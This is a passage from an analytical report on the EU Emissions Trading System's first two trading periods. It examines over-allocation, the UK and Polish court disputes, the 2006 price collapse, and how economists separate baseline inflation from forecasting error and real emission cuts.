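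These cuts averaged about 97 million allowances a year. Ellerman and Buchner estimate that governments may still have issued up to about 100 million more allowances for 2005 than plants would have needed without the trading system. Without the review, the excess could have been twice as large. Poland originally asked for about 285 million allowances a year, but its plants emitted roughly 205 Mt in 2005. Even after the Commission's largest known cut, Poland had a substantial surplus.

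The Commission could spot a forecast that was inconsistent with a country's other projections or past emissions, but it could not tell whether a steelworks had overstated its emissions by 5%. It later described the first phase as a learning period in which it had judged the plans pragmatically.

The Commission also refused to let 13 governments adjust allocations after the fact. Such adjustments could have taken allowances back from a company whose forecast growth never happened, which would have made an inflated forecast less profitable. But a company that invested in cleaner equipment might also have lost the allowances it no longer needed, which would have removed much of its reason to invest. The Commission wanted companies to know from the start how many allowances they would have, but this certainty also meant that a company could keep allowances it had received because of a mistaken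 forecast.

### The UK changes its forecast

In May 2004, the British environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that she had stressed to the Commission how important it was to scrutinise every country's plan. She warned that widely varying plans could affect competition (Hansard, *HC Deb 06 May 2004 vol 420 c83WS*, 2004). In July, the Commission approved the UK's plan for 736 million allowances.

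That October, the government raised its projection of emissions from the plants in the system over the three years by 56.1 Mt, or 7.6%, from its April figure. It planned to ask for another 19.8 million allowances, enough to cover about a third of the increase. In the announcement, published in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2004), the government described the April projections as interim. The Independent's *Industry fury as Beckett retreats over UK carbon allowances* attributes the revision to higher electricity demand and greater use of gas- and coal-fired power stations.

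The new forecast made the existing cap look much stricter. The government's percentages imply that its April projection was about 738 Mt, so the approved cap of 736 Mt had required almost no reduction. The same cap was more than 7% below the revised business-as-usual projection. The government could ask for a higher cap and still say, as edie reported, that its plan was 5.2% below business as usual.

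Critics suspected that the government was giving in to industry. Most of the extra allowances would go to power generators, and Friends of the Earth asked the Commission to reject the change. Twenty million allowances were worth about £200 million at the price The Independent reported the following spring, about £10 a tonne.

In November 2004, the UK asked to revise its emissions plan, four months after the Commission had approved the original (The Engineer, *EU rejects new UK emissions plan*). The Commission formally refused in April 2005, arguing that the market could not work well unless approved totals stayed fixed. The UK issued the 736 million allowances so that its companies could start trading, and took the Commission to the EU's Court of First Instance.

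In November 2005, the court ruled for the UK in Case T-178/05. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, *United Kingdom v. Commission of the European Communities*, a government could propose changes to its plan, including a higher total, until it made its final allocation decision. The court reasoned that a government should be able to correct a plan that relied on wrong information. It also called the Commission's fears for the market "at the very least, exaggerated" (Smith, 2005, *Court sides with UK in carbon case*), because the UK had asked to raise its total by only 2.7%, seven weeks before trading began.

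The ruling meant that the Commission had to consider the request, but it did not have to grant it. Early in 2006, the Commission refused again, this time because the UK had submitted the revised plan too late. The CBI, the main British business lobby, complained that the court had just ruled out that reason, as IEMA's *UK mulls appealing second CO2 emission plan rebuff* (2006) reports. The power company Drax and others challenged the second refusal, but the court dismissed their case as inadmissible in June 2007, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Drax Power and Others v Commission of the European Communities*. By then the trading period had six months left, and the cap was still 736 million.

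The National Audit Office found that British plants emitted slightly more over the three years than the government's final, higher business-as-usual forecast, and 13% more than their allocation. The forecast total was close because errors in different sectors offset each other. Industries other than power received allowances in line with their forecasts but emitted nearly 15% less than their allocations, so power stations must have emitted more than the government expected. The forecasts were therefore too high in the sectors where a higher forecast brought more free allowances. However, companies in a later survey most often attributed their surplus to falling output, which even an honest forecaster could have failed to predict.

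The UK had found a real error, and the Commission refused to correct it, holding British companies to a cap based on a forecast it knew the government had abandoned. But the Commission also had reason to refuse, because if governments may revise their forecasts after approval, those that underestimated emissions will ask for more allowances, while those that overestimated them have no reason to say so. A fair rule would have had to reopen both kinds of forecast, which would have left companies unsure of the total number of allowances for even longer.

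### The first verified emissions

For 2005, governments gave plants 2,087.9 million allowances, and the plants emitted 2,006.6 Mt, leaving a surplus of 81.3 million allowances, or 3.9%. Traders call a plant or country long if it has more allowances than emissions, and short if it has fewer. Ellerman and Buchner's figures show that countries differed widely.

| Country | Allocated, 2005 (Mt) | Emitted, 2005 (Mt) | Long (+) or short (−), % of allocation |
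|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51 |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +13 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4 |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6 |
| UK | 206.0 | 242.5 | −18 |
| All 23 countries | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +3.9 |

Lithuanian plants received twice as many allowances as they needed, and only three were short. Kettner and colleagues found almost no plants short of allowances in the Czech Republic, Estonia or Slovakia either. British companies, by contrast, accounted for about 60% of the net demand for allowances from other countries, so they were in effect paying companies in countries with looser plans, much as Beckett had feared.

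Allocations differed just as clearly between industries. Across the EU, power and heat plants received about 3% fewer allowances than they needed to cover their emissions, while every other industry received more than it needed. Iron and steel, paper, and ceramics each had a surplus of more than 15%. This is roughly what one would expect if governments were lenient with exporting industries and asked power companies to make most of the cuts.

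Some of these numbers are approximate. Many Polish plants had not yet reported, so Ellerman and Buchner extrapolated from those that had. With data available by January 2007, Kettner and colleagues put Poland's surplus at 18.5%, the UK's shortfall at 15.2% and the overall surplus at 4.6%. Denmark appeared to have a 29% surplus, but it had handed out 40% of its three-year total in the first year. The figures also leave out most of the allowances that governments held in reserve for new plants and other purposes. Including them raises the overall 2005 surplus to about 8%.

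Traders learned from the surplus that allowances were much less scarce than they had thought. The surplus alone is not enough to establish whether governments had inflated their forecasts, growth had been weaker than expected, or companies had cut their emissions.

### From €29 to almost nothing

Until the spring of 2006, traders knew the total number of allowances but had only a rough idea of total emissions. Many expected a shortage. On 21 April, the trade newsletter *Carbon Market Europe* carried a guest editorial arguing that the price was still too low. On Monday 24 April, the price closed at €29.20 per allowance.

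The next day, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allocations, and the price fell by about 10%. France and the Belgian region of Wallonia then reported similar surpluses, while Spain's shortfall proved smaller than expected. By Friday 28 April, the price was €13.35, down 54% in four days. The Commission published the full data on 15 May, after most of the price adjustment was over.

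Much of the surplus of allowances was in eastern Europe, where governments were slow to set up the electronic registries that companies needed to trade. In June 2005, only nine of the 25 countries had issued their allowances, and only about half of the approved total was in circulation. Buyers were competing for part of the supply, which probably helped to keep the price up. That high price had made it seem that governments had not issued too many allowances, as some suspected. Companies that sold before late April 2006 profited from allowances that later buyers could get for half the price.

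The price did not fall straight to zero, because companies could still use their spare 2005 allowances in 2006 and 2007. A cold winter or a rise in gas prices, which makes coal more attractive, might have caused a shortage in those years. Suppose traders saw a one-in-four chance of a shortage that would push the price to €40, the fine for each missing tonne. They would then have paid about €10 for an allowance. The price stayed near €15 until late September 2006 and then fell again.

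The price of an allowance fell to nearly zero as the end of 2007 approached and a shortage became ever less likely. The National Audit Office puts the cap for 2005–2007 at 6,542 Mt and verified emissions at 6,093 Mt, which left about 449 million allowances, or 7%, unused. Companies generally could not carry these over into 2008, so a spare allowance was useful only to a company that was still short, and there were far more spare allowances than such companies needed. Allowances for 2008 onwards traded separately, for some time at €25 to €28.

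## Telling inflated projections from forecasting error and real cuts

The surplus of allowances in 2005–2007 could have come from governments inflating their forecasts, from honest forecasting errors, or from companies cutting emissions, which was the purpose of the system. Registry records don't show which of these causes produced a spare allowance. Economists have tried several ways of telling them apart, and their answers differ a lot.

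Part of the disagreement is over what "over-allocated" means. Critics at the time often used the term for a cap that required smaller cuts than they wanted. Ellerman and Buchner reserve it for a cap above business-as-usual (BAU) emissions. If BAU emissions are 100 Mt, critics who wanted a cap of 95 Mt might call one of 98 Mt over-allocated, but companies would still have to cut 2 Mt.

### Why the surplus cannot settle the question

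Let A be the allowances that plants receive, E their verified emissions and B their BAU emissions. The surplus then has two parts:

A − E = (A − B) + (B − E)

The first part is over-allocation, which is negative when a cap requires cuts, and the second is abatement. Registries record A and E, but nobody can measure B. Each tonne added to the estimate of B counts as one tonne less over-allocation and one tonne more abatement, so the surplus stays the same. Two estimates for 2005 from Ellerman and Buchner show how much the split depends on the estimate of B (all figures in millions of tonnes).

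| Estimated BAU emissions | Over-allocation | Abatement | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,150 | −62 | 143 | 81 |
| 2,014 | 74 | 7 | 81 |

The higher estimate uses companies' reports of their past emissions without adjustment, while the lower one assumes that those reports were 6.4% too high. The higher estimate implies that the cap was tight and companies cut more than it required, whereas the lower one implies that nearly all of the surplus existed before any company cut its emissions.

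Over-allocation can itself have several causes. Suppose a ministry privately expects emissions of P, publishes a forecast of F and issues A allowances. Then:

A − B = (A − F) + (F − P) + (P − B)

These terms are the cut or bonus that the ministry openly planned, the inflation, and the honest error. Suppose the ministry forecasts emissions of 110 and issues 108 allowances, and BAU emissions turn out to be 100. The forecast was 10 too high. If the ministry expected 110, all 10 is honest error. If it expected 101, 9 is inflation and 1 is honest error. An allocation plan contains the published forecast (F) but not what the ministry privately expected (P), so even someone with a perfect estimate of BAU emissions couldn't separate inflation from honest error using the plan alone.

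Data on individual plants don't solve the problem either, because some plants will have surplus allowances even under a tight and fair cap. Plants that can cut emissions cheaply will cut more than they need to and sell the allowances they don't use. Others will have a surplus because they lost orders. Ellerman and Buchner object to calling a plant that lost orders over-allocated unless one would also call a busy plant under-allocated.

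### Counting the plants that were short

Plant data are more useful when added up by country. If a government issued far too many allowances, almost none of its plants should be short. Ellerman and Buchner turn this into a number, the net ratio:

net ratio = net position ÷ gross position on the same side

In Germany, for example, the long plants had 46.2 million allowances too many and the short plants had 25.3 million too few. The country as a whole was long by 20.9 million, so its ratio is 20.9/46.2, or +0.45. In Lithuania, only three plants were short, by about 7,000 allowances in total, so the ratio is +1.0. In Britain, the short plants had 50.9 million allowances too few and the country as a whole was short by 36.4 million, so its ratio is −36.4/50.9, or −0.72.

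Ellerman and Buchner suspect over-allocation where the ratio is above +0.6. Eleven countries, which issued 71% of all allowances, are below that threshold. The rest issued 29% but needed only about 24% to cover their emissions. The difference, 5% of all allowances or about 100 million, is the possible excess for 2005.

Ellerman and Buchner chose 0.6 as a fairly low threshold, with no theory behind the exact figure, and noted that most allowances still came from countries below it. A ratio of +0.6 means that for every 100 allowances the long plants had to spare, the short plants lacked 40. Using this threshold means assuming that ordinary luck and differences in the cost of cutting emissions would produce a shortfall at least that large. That is reasonable if luck varies from plant to plant, but much less so for a mild winter or a slack year, which can make nearly every plant in a country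 long at once.

Denmark has a ratio of +0.99, but its national CO2 emissions rose 22% in 1996 and fell 13% the next year, so a single year's surplus means little there. The surplus would also have been 4.6 million allowances instead of 10.8 million if Denmark had spread its allocation evenly over the three years.

The test can also miss a loose cap. Sweden's plants had a surplus of 13.3% and France's had 12.7%, but only France is above the threshold, because Sweden distributed its allowances less evenly and left 204 plants short. A government can pass the test if it hands out too many allowances carelessly, or if it inflates the forecasts of some industries and leaves others short, as in the UK.

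Countries with almost the same ratio can also differ widely in how much they over-allocated. Lithuania gave its plants 13.5 million allowances, although Ellerman and Buchner estimate their BAU emissions at 8.9 Mt. About two-thirds of its surplus was therefore over-allocation, even if its reported past emissions are accurate. Poland's ratio is +0.98, but its plants received only about 6 million more allowances than their estimated BAU emissions, out of a surplus of 30 million. The figure of 100 million counts every spare allowance in both countries as over-allocation. That would be right only if nobody there abated anything and 2005 was a normal year, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

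### Estimating what emissions would have been

A more direct approach is to estimate BAU emissions and compare them with both the allowances and the verified emissions. Ellerman and Buchner started from the emissions companies had reported for the years around 2002. They adjusted these upward for economic growth and downward for the usual decline in emissions per unit of output. This gave BAU emissions of 2,150 Mt in 2005 and abatement of 143 Mt.

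The abatement estimate depends heavily on the assumed decline in emissions per unit of GDP, which was 2.7% a year in the late 1990s but only 0.8% a year between 2000 and 2004. Ellerman and Buchner used the later trend. With the earlier one, estimated abatement falls to roughly 20 Mt. They had good reason to use the later trend, because emissions were still rising in 2004 and a return to the 2002 level within a year would have required an improvement of about 6%, far above past rates.

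The reported past emissions are a weaker point, because companies knew that their free allowances would depend on them. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that abatement would disappear if these figures were inflated by about 5% in western Europe and 12% in the east. They thought both unlikely as averages, but suspected more bias in the east, where the unadjusted figures implied that companies had cut emissions by 12%. A cut that large is hard to believe, because many of these companies could not yet trade. They concluded that abatement in 2005 was probably between 50 and 200 Mt.

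Later researchers avoided the companies' figures by using older statistics on industrial emissions. *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson and Di Maria, 2011) estimates each country's BAU emissions with a dynamic panel model, which predicts a country's emissions partly from its own earlier emissions. An earlier working paper with the same title (Di Maria, Anderson and Convery, 2009) gives a very different total for the three years.

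| Total for 2005–2007 | Working paper, 2009 | Published paper, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-allocation (million allowances) | 376 | 280 |
| Abatement (Mt) | 107 | 247 |
| "Emissions inflation" (Mt) | 119 | 73 |
| Net change in emissions (Mt) | +12 | −174 |

According to the working paper, the trading system slightly increased emissions, but according to the published paper, it reduced them by 174 Mt. The difference of 186 Mt is about 3% of the roughly 6,100 Mt that plants emitted over the period. Raising estimated BAU emissions by 3% is therefore enough to change the first result into the second. Few models of national emissions are accurate to 3%, and a small change in the data or the equation can easily shift a prediction by that much.

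"Emissions inflation" here means that a country emitted more than the model predicted. Unlike in baseline inflation, the extra emissions are real. For example, a company might have run an old boiler harder in 2006 if it expected its next free allowances to depend on its 2006 emissions. Both versions suggest uncertainty about future rules as a possible cause. Abrell, Ndoye Faye and Zachmann (2011), in *Assessing the impact of the EU ETS using firm level data*, also argue that firms try to raise their emissions in a base year, but do not measure this effect.

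Some "emissions inflation" would appear even if nobody had behaved in this way. The inflation total covers countries that emitted more than predicted, and the abatement total covers countries that emitted less, so ordinary prediction errors add to both. If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 3% for each country, a trading system with no effect would still show, on average, about 73 Mt of apparent inflation and 73 Mt of apparent abatement. The published estimate of inflation is also 73 Mt. The exact match is a coincidence, but the inflation figure could be mostly noise. The published abatement figure is more than three times as large, so it is harder to attribute to prediction error.

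Data on individual plants and firms give some evidence that abatement was real. Chèze, Chevallier and colleagues studied 1,453 power plants and found that the trading system had some effect on their emissions in the first period. Abrell and colleagues found that firms cut more when the second period began and the price rose from about €1 to €22. Firms that responded to €22 probably also responded to the similar prices of 2005 and early 2006. Plants' surplus of allowances also shrank, from 3.9% in 2005 to about 3% for the first two years in Ellerman and Buchner's later count, and 2.3% for all three years in Abrell and colleagues' count. The surplus may have shrunk because companies stopped cutting emissions as the price fell, or because the forecast economic growth arrived late.

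### Whether the excess went where it paid

Honest forecasters should sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate, and they should not overestimate more often when they stand to gain from a high forecast. One possible test is to compare the forecast errors of governments and industries that had more to gain from a high forecast with the errors of those that had less.

The eight eastern members in Ellerman and Buchner's data risked the least by setting a loose cap. Their emissions had fallen by over 35% between 1990 and 2000, according to Reilly and Paltsev's *An Analysis of the European Emission Trading Scheme* (2005), so they could expect to meet their Kyoto targets however many allowances they gave their companies. These countries issued 21% of the allowances for 2005 but had 82% of the net surplus. Their plants had a net surplus of 15%, compared with 1% in the fifteen older members.

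Eastern governments had also issued 9% more allowances than the emissions their companies reported for the base period, while western governments issued 1.5% fewer. Some increase was reasonable, because the eastern economies grew by 15% between 2002 and 2005. But their CO2 emissions had risen by only 0.2% a year since 2000, as old factories closed or became more efficient.

Honest forecasting error could also explain the surpluses. Eastern governments had poor historical data and economies in the middle of restructuring, so they relied more on projections, which were bound to be less accurate. We might still expect some of them to be too low, yet all eight countries had more allowances than emissions. However, the eight forecasts were not independent. If everyone underestimated how quickly post-communist industry was becoming more efficient, all eight would be too high for the same reason.

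Within western Europe, the pattern mostly disappears. Reilly and Paltsev report how far above its Kyoto target each country expected to be in 2010. Spain expected to be 33% above and Ireland 16%, and both kept their plants short of allowances, as one would predict. But Denmark expected to be 37% above and Finland 16.5%, and their plants had surpluses of 29% and 26%. The UK was on course to meet its target and had the tightest cap. Tight Kyoto targets evidently did not force governments to be strict with their companies, perhaps because governments could make up the difference elsewhere.

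The differences between industries fit the incentives better, at least in the west. Power stations there face little foreign competition, and they received 6.3% fewer allowances than they needed, while the main industrial sectors had an average surplus of 9.5%. In the east, even power stations had a surplus of 15%. Because large power companies accounted for most of the shortage, the median firm in Abrell and colleagues' sample of 2,101 still received 15% more allowances than it needed to cover its emissions.

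A government can favour its exporters without lying, though. The UK openly asked its power companies to make all the cuts, a choice that belongs in the planned term of the equation (A − F). Exposure to trade also doesn't explain the differences among industries very well. Makers of bricks and ceramics had a surplus of 17% in western Europe, slightly more than steelmakers, although few people import bricks from another continent.

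Steel is the most suspicious case. Across the EU, steelworks and coke plants received 25% more allowances than they emitted, but steel output in 2005 was about 3% higher than in 2002. Disappointing growth could explain a gap this large only if governments had expected output to grow by more than a quarter in three years. That leaves inflated reports of past emissions, openly generous allocations, or real cuts. Part of the gap could also come from bookkeeping, since steelworks often pipe their waste gases to a power station, and the allowances and the emissions can then be counted in different sectors.

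### Forecasts by people with nothing to gain

In their commentary *False confidences*, Grubb and Ferrario (2006) estimate that honest error makes forecasts of emissions from the covered sectors uncertain by at least 2% a year in either direction, and that there is also an upward bias of about 1% a year, which they call "projection inflation". Over the three years from 2003, the last year for which governments had data when they wrote their plans, to the middle of the trading period, this comes to an uncertainty of 6% and a bias of 3%. But we can't treat all of the bias as strategic without knowing that people with no stake in the forecasts don't make the same mistake.

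Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006) provide a useful check because they made their own forecast in *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II*. They were academics and consultants who wanted tighter caps, so a high forecast would have weakened their case. They also had the verified emissions for 2005, which governments had lacked. Even so, their model of the power sector ran about 125 Mt too high. About 100 Mt of this arose because the model shut down gas plants that were more expensive than coal, while many actually kept running because their owners were under contract to pay for the gas whether or not they used it. The other 25 Mt was a general excess over verified emissions.

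An error of 125 Mt is about 6% of the emissions of all covered plants and larger than the entire surplus for 2005. Neuhoff and colleagues also note that models in general had tended to predict emissions growth that did not happen. A straight line through past emissions gave a lower forecast than their central scenarios.

Traders made a similar mistake with their own money. Those who paid €29 for an allowance in April 2006 had no reason to want a high estimate of emissions, and they lost half their money within a week. Traders already knew the number of allowances, so by Ellerman and Buchner's reasoning they had either overestimated BAU emissions or underestimated how much companies would cut. The first auction of US sulphur dioxide allowances had likewise shown that emissions, and so demand for allowances, were much lower than expected. Ellerman and Buchner add that American trading systems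 have always produced cuts that nobody foresaw, because forecasters think of large machines and overlook the small changes that plant managers make.

Reilly and Paltsev's model is a weaker control. It put the allowance price at €0.60 to €0.90, which implies business-as-usual emissions slightly above the cap. That projection turned out to be far too high. But outside modellers had little data on the covered plants beyond what governments had collected, so any padding in that data could have inflated their projections too.

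The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, opened in 2009 with a cap of 188 million tons a year. The states sell most of the allowances at auction, so a power company could not get them free by predicting high emissions. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA 2014) reports that emissions were still about 35% below the cumulative cap, mainly because cheap natural gas displaced other fuels. The market's planners in the mid-2000s had little reason to expect gas to become so cheap.

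RGGI is an imperfect comparison because, according to *Updated State Air Emissions Regulations*, the states deliberately left room for growth in the cap. It is also unclear how much the programme itself reduced emissions. RGGI's *Retrospective Analysis Draft White Paper* (2010) examined why emissions fell between 2005 and 2009 but did not try to estimate the programme's contribution. A white paper by EEANY, a New York power-industry group, cites an estimate that emissions would have been 24% higher without the programme, and treats it as an upper bound. Even if that estimate is right, emissions without the programme would have been about 19% below the cap. People with little to gain can therefore set a cap much too high, though some of the excess here was intentional.

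### Russian plants that made more waste gas

Researchers could measure gaming directly in one part of the Kyoto system, joint implementation, which let a company in one industrialised country earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to buyers in another. Four Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), which warm the climate thousands of times more per tonne than CO2. Destroying the gas cost less than the credits were worth, so a plant could earn more by producing more waste gas to destroy.

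Anja Kollmuss and a colleague at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) compared the plants' waste before and after the credits began. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports their finding that SF6 waste at one plant rose from a historical level of about 2% of production to 16.9% once the plant was claiming credits. *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (Physics Today, 2015) adds that at least two plants increased their waste gases without a matching increase in their main product, and that credits for some gases could bring in more than it cost to make the main product.

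Honest error is unlikely to explain these figures. Engineers know roughly how much waste a process makes, the plants had years of records from before anyone paid for the waste, and the increase began when the payments did. Forecasts of national emissions have no comparable benchmark. The usual safeguards were also missing. Three of the four projects started with limits meant to prevent this behaviour, but these were later dropped, and the fourth never had any. Russia approved the projects itself and had little reason to be strict, since it had far more Kyoto allowances than it needed.

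Countries with more to lose from issuing bad credits usually issued better ones. SEI's *Joint implementation undermined global climate ambition study finds* estimates that credits for about 600 Mt may not have represented real cuts. According to Yeo, more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine raised serious doubts, while the researchers rated 97% of German credits and 70% of Polish ones as sound. Each credit Germany issued used up part of a Kyoto allowance that it needed. Poland had spare allowances, as Russia did, but its credits were much better, so a slack target alone does not make cheating inevitable.

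These plants show that companies will inflate a baseline when it pays well and nobody stops them. They are a poor guide to how much European governments or companies inflated theirs in 2004. A Russian plant could earn more from credits than it spent making its main product. A European steelworks could gain a few per cent more allowances, but officials compared its claims with other data and its rivals were watching.

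### How much of the surplus each explanation can bear

Abatement could account for about two-fifths of the surplus. The National Audit Office's figures imply that about 449 million allowances went unused over the three years, and Anderson and Di Maria estimate a net cut of 174 Mt, which is 39% of that. The working paper by Di Maria and colleagues implies that abatement explains none of the surplus, but this is hard to reconcile with a price above €20 for much of the first year and with the evidence from power plants. Abatement's share was probably higher in 2005 alone, when even Ellerman and Buchner's lower figure of 50 Mt would explain more than half of the surplus.

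If abatement was 174 Mt, BAU emissions were about 275 Mt (4%) below the cap. Honest error could explain the whole gap. Neuhoff and colleagues' forecast was off by 6%, even though they had better data and no allowances to gain, and even the bias that Grubb and Ferrario regard as inflation is only about 3%. Much of the gap may also have been in reserves that governments kept for new plants and other purposes. Abrell and colleagues' surplus of 2.3%, or about 140 million allowances, appears to exclude most of these reserves. That surplus is smaller than the 174 Mt of abatement, so by this count existing plants received slightly fewer allowances than their BAU emissions would have required.

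Inflation therefore isn't needed to explain the total, but it could plausibly explain part of the eastern surplus. In 2005, eastern plants received about 16 million more allowances than Ellerman and Buchner's unadjusted estimate of their business-as-usual emissions. If eastern plants made no cuts, the excess was 67 million, most of the EU's net surplus that year. In that case, much of the inflation would have been in the past emissions that companies reported, and less in governments' growth forecasts. Both figures include honest error, so neither is an estimate of inflation.

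The best evidence of inflated claims comes from the allowances that the Commission cut from Poland's plan. Poland had asked for 30% more allowances a year than its plants had reported emitting in the base period, even though the country's CO2 emissions had barely changed since 2000. To forecast a need for that many allowances, even an optimistic ministry would have had to assume that the economy would grow strongly and that Polish industry would suddenly stop becoming more efficient.

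## What happened when the European Commission replaced national figures

For the second trading period, 2008–2012, governments again proposed high caps, which came to about 5% more than their plants had emitted in 2005. But the European Commission now had verified emissions, which it had lacked in 2004, and it used them to calculate a maximum cap for each country. Governments that had asked for more had to come down to that maximum. This turned the proposed 5% rise into a fall of about 5%. By October 2007, the Commission had fixed the total at 2.08 billion allowances a year, more than 10% below what governments had proposed, according to a press release reproduced in OPCOM's *Emissions trading*. (OPCOM runs Romania's electricity market.)

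### The formula, term by term

The Commission published its method in November 2006, with its first ten decisions. In the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2006)725* (2006), the formula is in essence:

maximum cap = (E × G × C) + N

E stands for the verified emissions of a country's plants in 2005, plus estimates for plants that had no verified report or had opted out of the first period. These data were much better than the figures companies had supplied in 2004. Companies had to hand in an allowance for every tonne they reported for 2005, so exaggerating would have cost them money. The Commission did not announce that it would use the 2005 figures until May 2006, when it was too late for anyone to respond by running a plant harder in 2005.

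A single year can be unusual, but the Commission argued that weather and other influences mostly cancel out, and that energy use in the EU had barely changed between 2004 and 2005. It was willing to correct the figure for a country that could show exceptional circumstances.

G is the country's expected economic growth between 2005 and 2010, the middle year of the trading period. Among the first ten countries, it ranged from 9.6% for Germany to 50% for Latvia. C is the expected change in carbon intensity (emissions per unit of economic output) over the same five years. For every country, the Commission took it from PRIMES, an energy model run by experts at the University of Athens. N covers plants that joined the system in the second period and had independently verified emissions.

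Suppose a country's plants emitted 100 Mt in 2005, its economy is expected to grow by 20%, and the model predicts a 15% fall in carbon intensity. The maximum cap is then 100 × 1.20 × 0.85, or 102 Mt, plus any newly covered emissions.

The Commission then made its own adjustment to C. It started from a scenario with an allowance price of €12 in 2010, rising to €20 in 2020, but considered the improvement in this scenario too slow because companies would also respond to fuel costs, government programmes and public opinion. It assumed that carbon intensity would improve by an extra 0.5% a year, or 2.5% over the five years. In the example, this lowers the cap from 102 to 99 Mt, which turns a small rise into a small fall. The Commission gave reasons for expecting faster improvement but no calculation to support the 0.5%.

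Across the EU, this adjustment may account for about a quarter of the total reduction. The Commission also had a reason to forecast low emissions, just as governments had a reason to forecast high ones. It later told the court that it had wanted allowances to be scarce enough to prevent another collapse in their price.

The Commission made further deductions from the caps of countries that were not on course to meet their Kyoto targets. If a government planned to buy emission rights abroad but could not show contracts or a budget for them, the Commission took part of the missing amount off the cap, in proportion to the plants' share of national emissions. It also checked transport forecasts, which governments had an incentive to set too low, because low emissions from cars and lorries appear to leave more room for industry under the national target. Suppose transport emitted 100 Mt in 2005,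 the government expects a rise of 4%, and the Commission's model predicts 10%. The gap is 6 Mt, so if the plants produce 45% of national emissions, the cap falls by 45% of 6 Mt, or 2.7 Mt.

### Poland's request and what its plants emitted

Poland filed its plan on 30 June 2006, six weeks after the Commission had published the 2005 emissions. It asked for 284.6 million allowances a year, almost the same number as in its first plan, although its plants had emitted only about 203 Mt in 2005. In March 2007, the Commission cut the request by 76.1 million, to 208.5 million a year. The details are in the Court of First Instance's *Republic of Poland v Commission of the European Communities* (2009).

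The approved cap included up to 6.3 Mt for newly covered plants. The remaining 202.2 Mt is almost exactly what Polish plants emitted in 2005, so the Commission must have expected falling carbon intensity to offset economic growth. The extra 0.5% a year accounts for only a small part of the cut, probably 5 or 6 Mt. Without it, the Commission would still have rejected about 70 Mt of the request.

The plants' verified emissions were 204.1 Mt in 2008, 191.2 Mt in 2009, 199.7 Mt in 2010 and 203.0 Mt in 2011, according to European Environment Agency data. The agency's *Climate and energy country profiles 2014* (2014) gives 196.6 Mt for 2012.

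| Poland | Mt a year | Compared with the 2008–2012 average |
|---|---|---|
| Requested cap | 284.6 | +43% |
| Approved cap | 208.5 | +5% |
| Verified emissions, 2005 | 203.1 | +2% |
| Verified emissions, average 2008–2012 | 198.9 | – |

The financial crisis explains very little of the gap, although the comparison is a little unfair to Poland because nobody writing a plan in 2006 could have foreseen the crisis. Under the original request, the plants would have had 80 million allowances to spare in 2008, before most of the damage. The Polish economy also kept growing, and the European Environment Agency's figures imply that it was about 10% larger in 2011 than in 2008, while the plants emitted slightly less. If emissions had instead risen by 3% every year after 2008, they would have averaged about 217 Mt, which is above the approved cap but still 68 Mt below the request.

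The approved cap was not especially strict. In *Wykorzystanie uprawnień do emisji gazów cieplarnianych przez emitentów krajowych w latach 2008–2012*, Krawiec (2017) found that the 744 Polish plants that reported in all five years emitted 991 Mt in total and had 30.6 million allowances left over. Some of the surplus may reflect real cuts. If the price of allowances led these plants to cut their emissions by 5%, their business-as-usual emissions would have been about 209 Mt a year, almost equal to the cap.

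Poland's 2006 request is stronger evidence of baseline inflation than its 2004 request, because the government now had verified figures for its plants' emissions and still asked for 40% more than the latest one. Such a large gap needs a very good explanation, and Poland did have one that didn't depend on a forecast. It had a large surplus under Kyoto, and it argued that the trading system existed to meet the Kyoto targets at the least economic cost and that nothing obliged it to cut further. On this view, the government could openly give its companies some of the surplus. But the directive also limited a cap to what was likely to be needed, so a government that wanted to hand out its surplus still had a reason to predict high emissions.

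The 76.1 million extra allowances in dispute each year would have been worth about €5.3 billion over the period at the average prices Krawiec reports for each year, although adding so many to the supply would have lowered the price.

### Where the largest cuts fell

Estonia lost an even larger share of its request. The European Commission's *Emissions trading* (2007), a press release on the Estonian plan, gives an approved cap of 12.7 Mt a year, 47.8% less than proposed, so Estonia must have asked for about 24.3 Mt. Another Commission release, also titled *Emissions trading* (2007), puts Bulgaria's cap 37.4% below its proposal and Romania's 20.7% below. The Financial Express' *Brussels gets tough on CO2 emissions* reports that Latvia had wanted to more than double its cap. Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia, Estonia and the Czech Republic all planned to challenge the Commission's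 decisions.

All seven are eastern members, which had little to lose under Kyoto from a loose cap. Denmark, by contrast, had a difficult Kyoto target. It proposed 24.5 million allowances a year, 2 million fewer than its plants had needed in 2005, and the Commission accepted the total, according to Agence Europe's *Commission's conditional go-ahead to Danish national quota allocation plan for period 2008-2012* (2007). Denmark's surplus in the first period had made it look like an exception to these incentives, but its proposal for the second period, when the Kyoto limits applied, fitted them well.

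### Poland and Estonia go to court

Poland sued in May 2007, arguing that the Commission had rejected its figures without showing that they were wrong. The Commission had said only that it could not rule out an overestimate in Poland's emissions for the years before 2005. Poland replied that it had reported those emissions under the UN climate convention, and that the Commission had reviewed them without objecting.

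Poland also defended its method of forecasting emissions industry by industry. The Commission had worked from the growth of the whole economy. It had a newer growth forecast, from February 2007, but didn't use it because that forecast covered only seven countries. The Commission also applied its model without first giving Poland a chance to comment on it.

The Commission mainly argued for equal treatment, because if each government could choose its own data and method, those that chose generously would get more allowances. It used 2005 emissions because independent experts had checked them in every country, whereas nobody had independently verified Poland's earlier figures for the trading system. It ignored the newer growth forecast because Poland had sent important information months late, and it thought a late plan should not benefit from fresher data than the others. It also insisted it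 had set only an upper limit. Britain, France, Denmark and Slovenia had used their own methods, but their totals were below the Commission's maximum, so it had not rejected them. The British government, whose companies had been short of allowances in the first period, supported the Commission in court.

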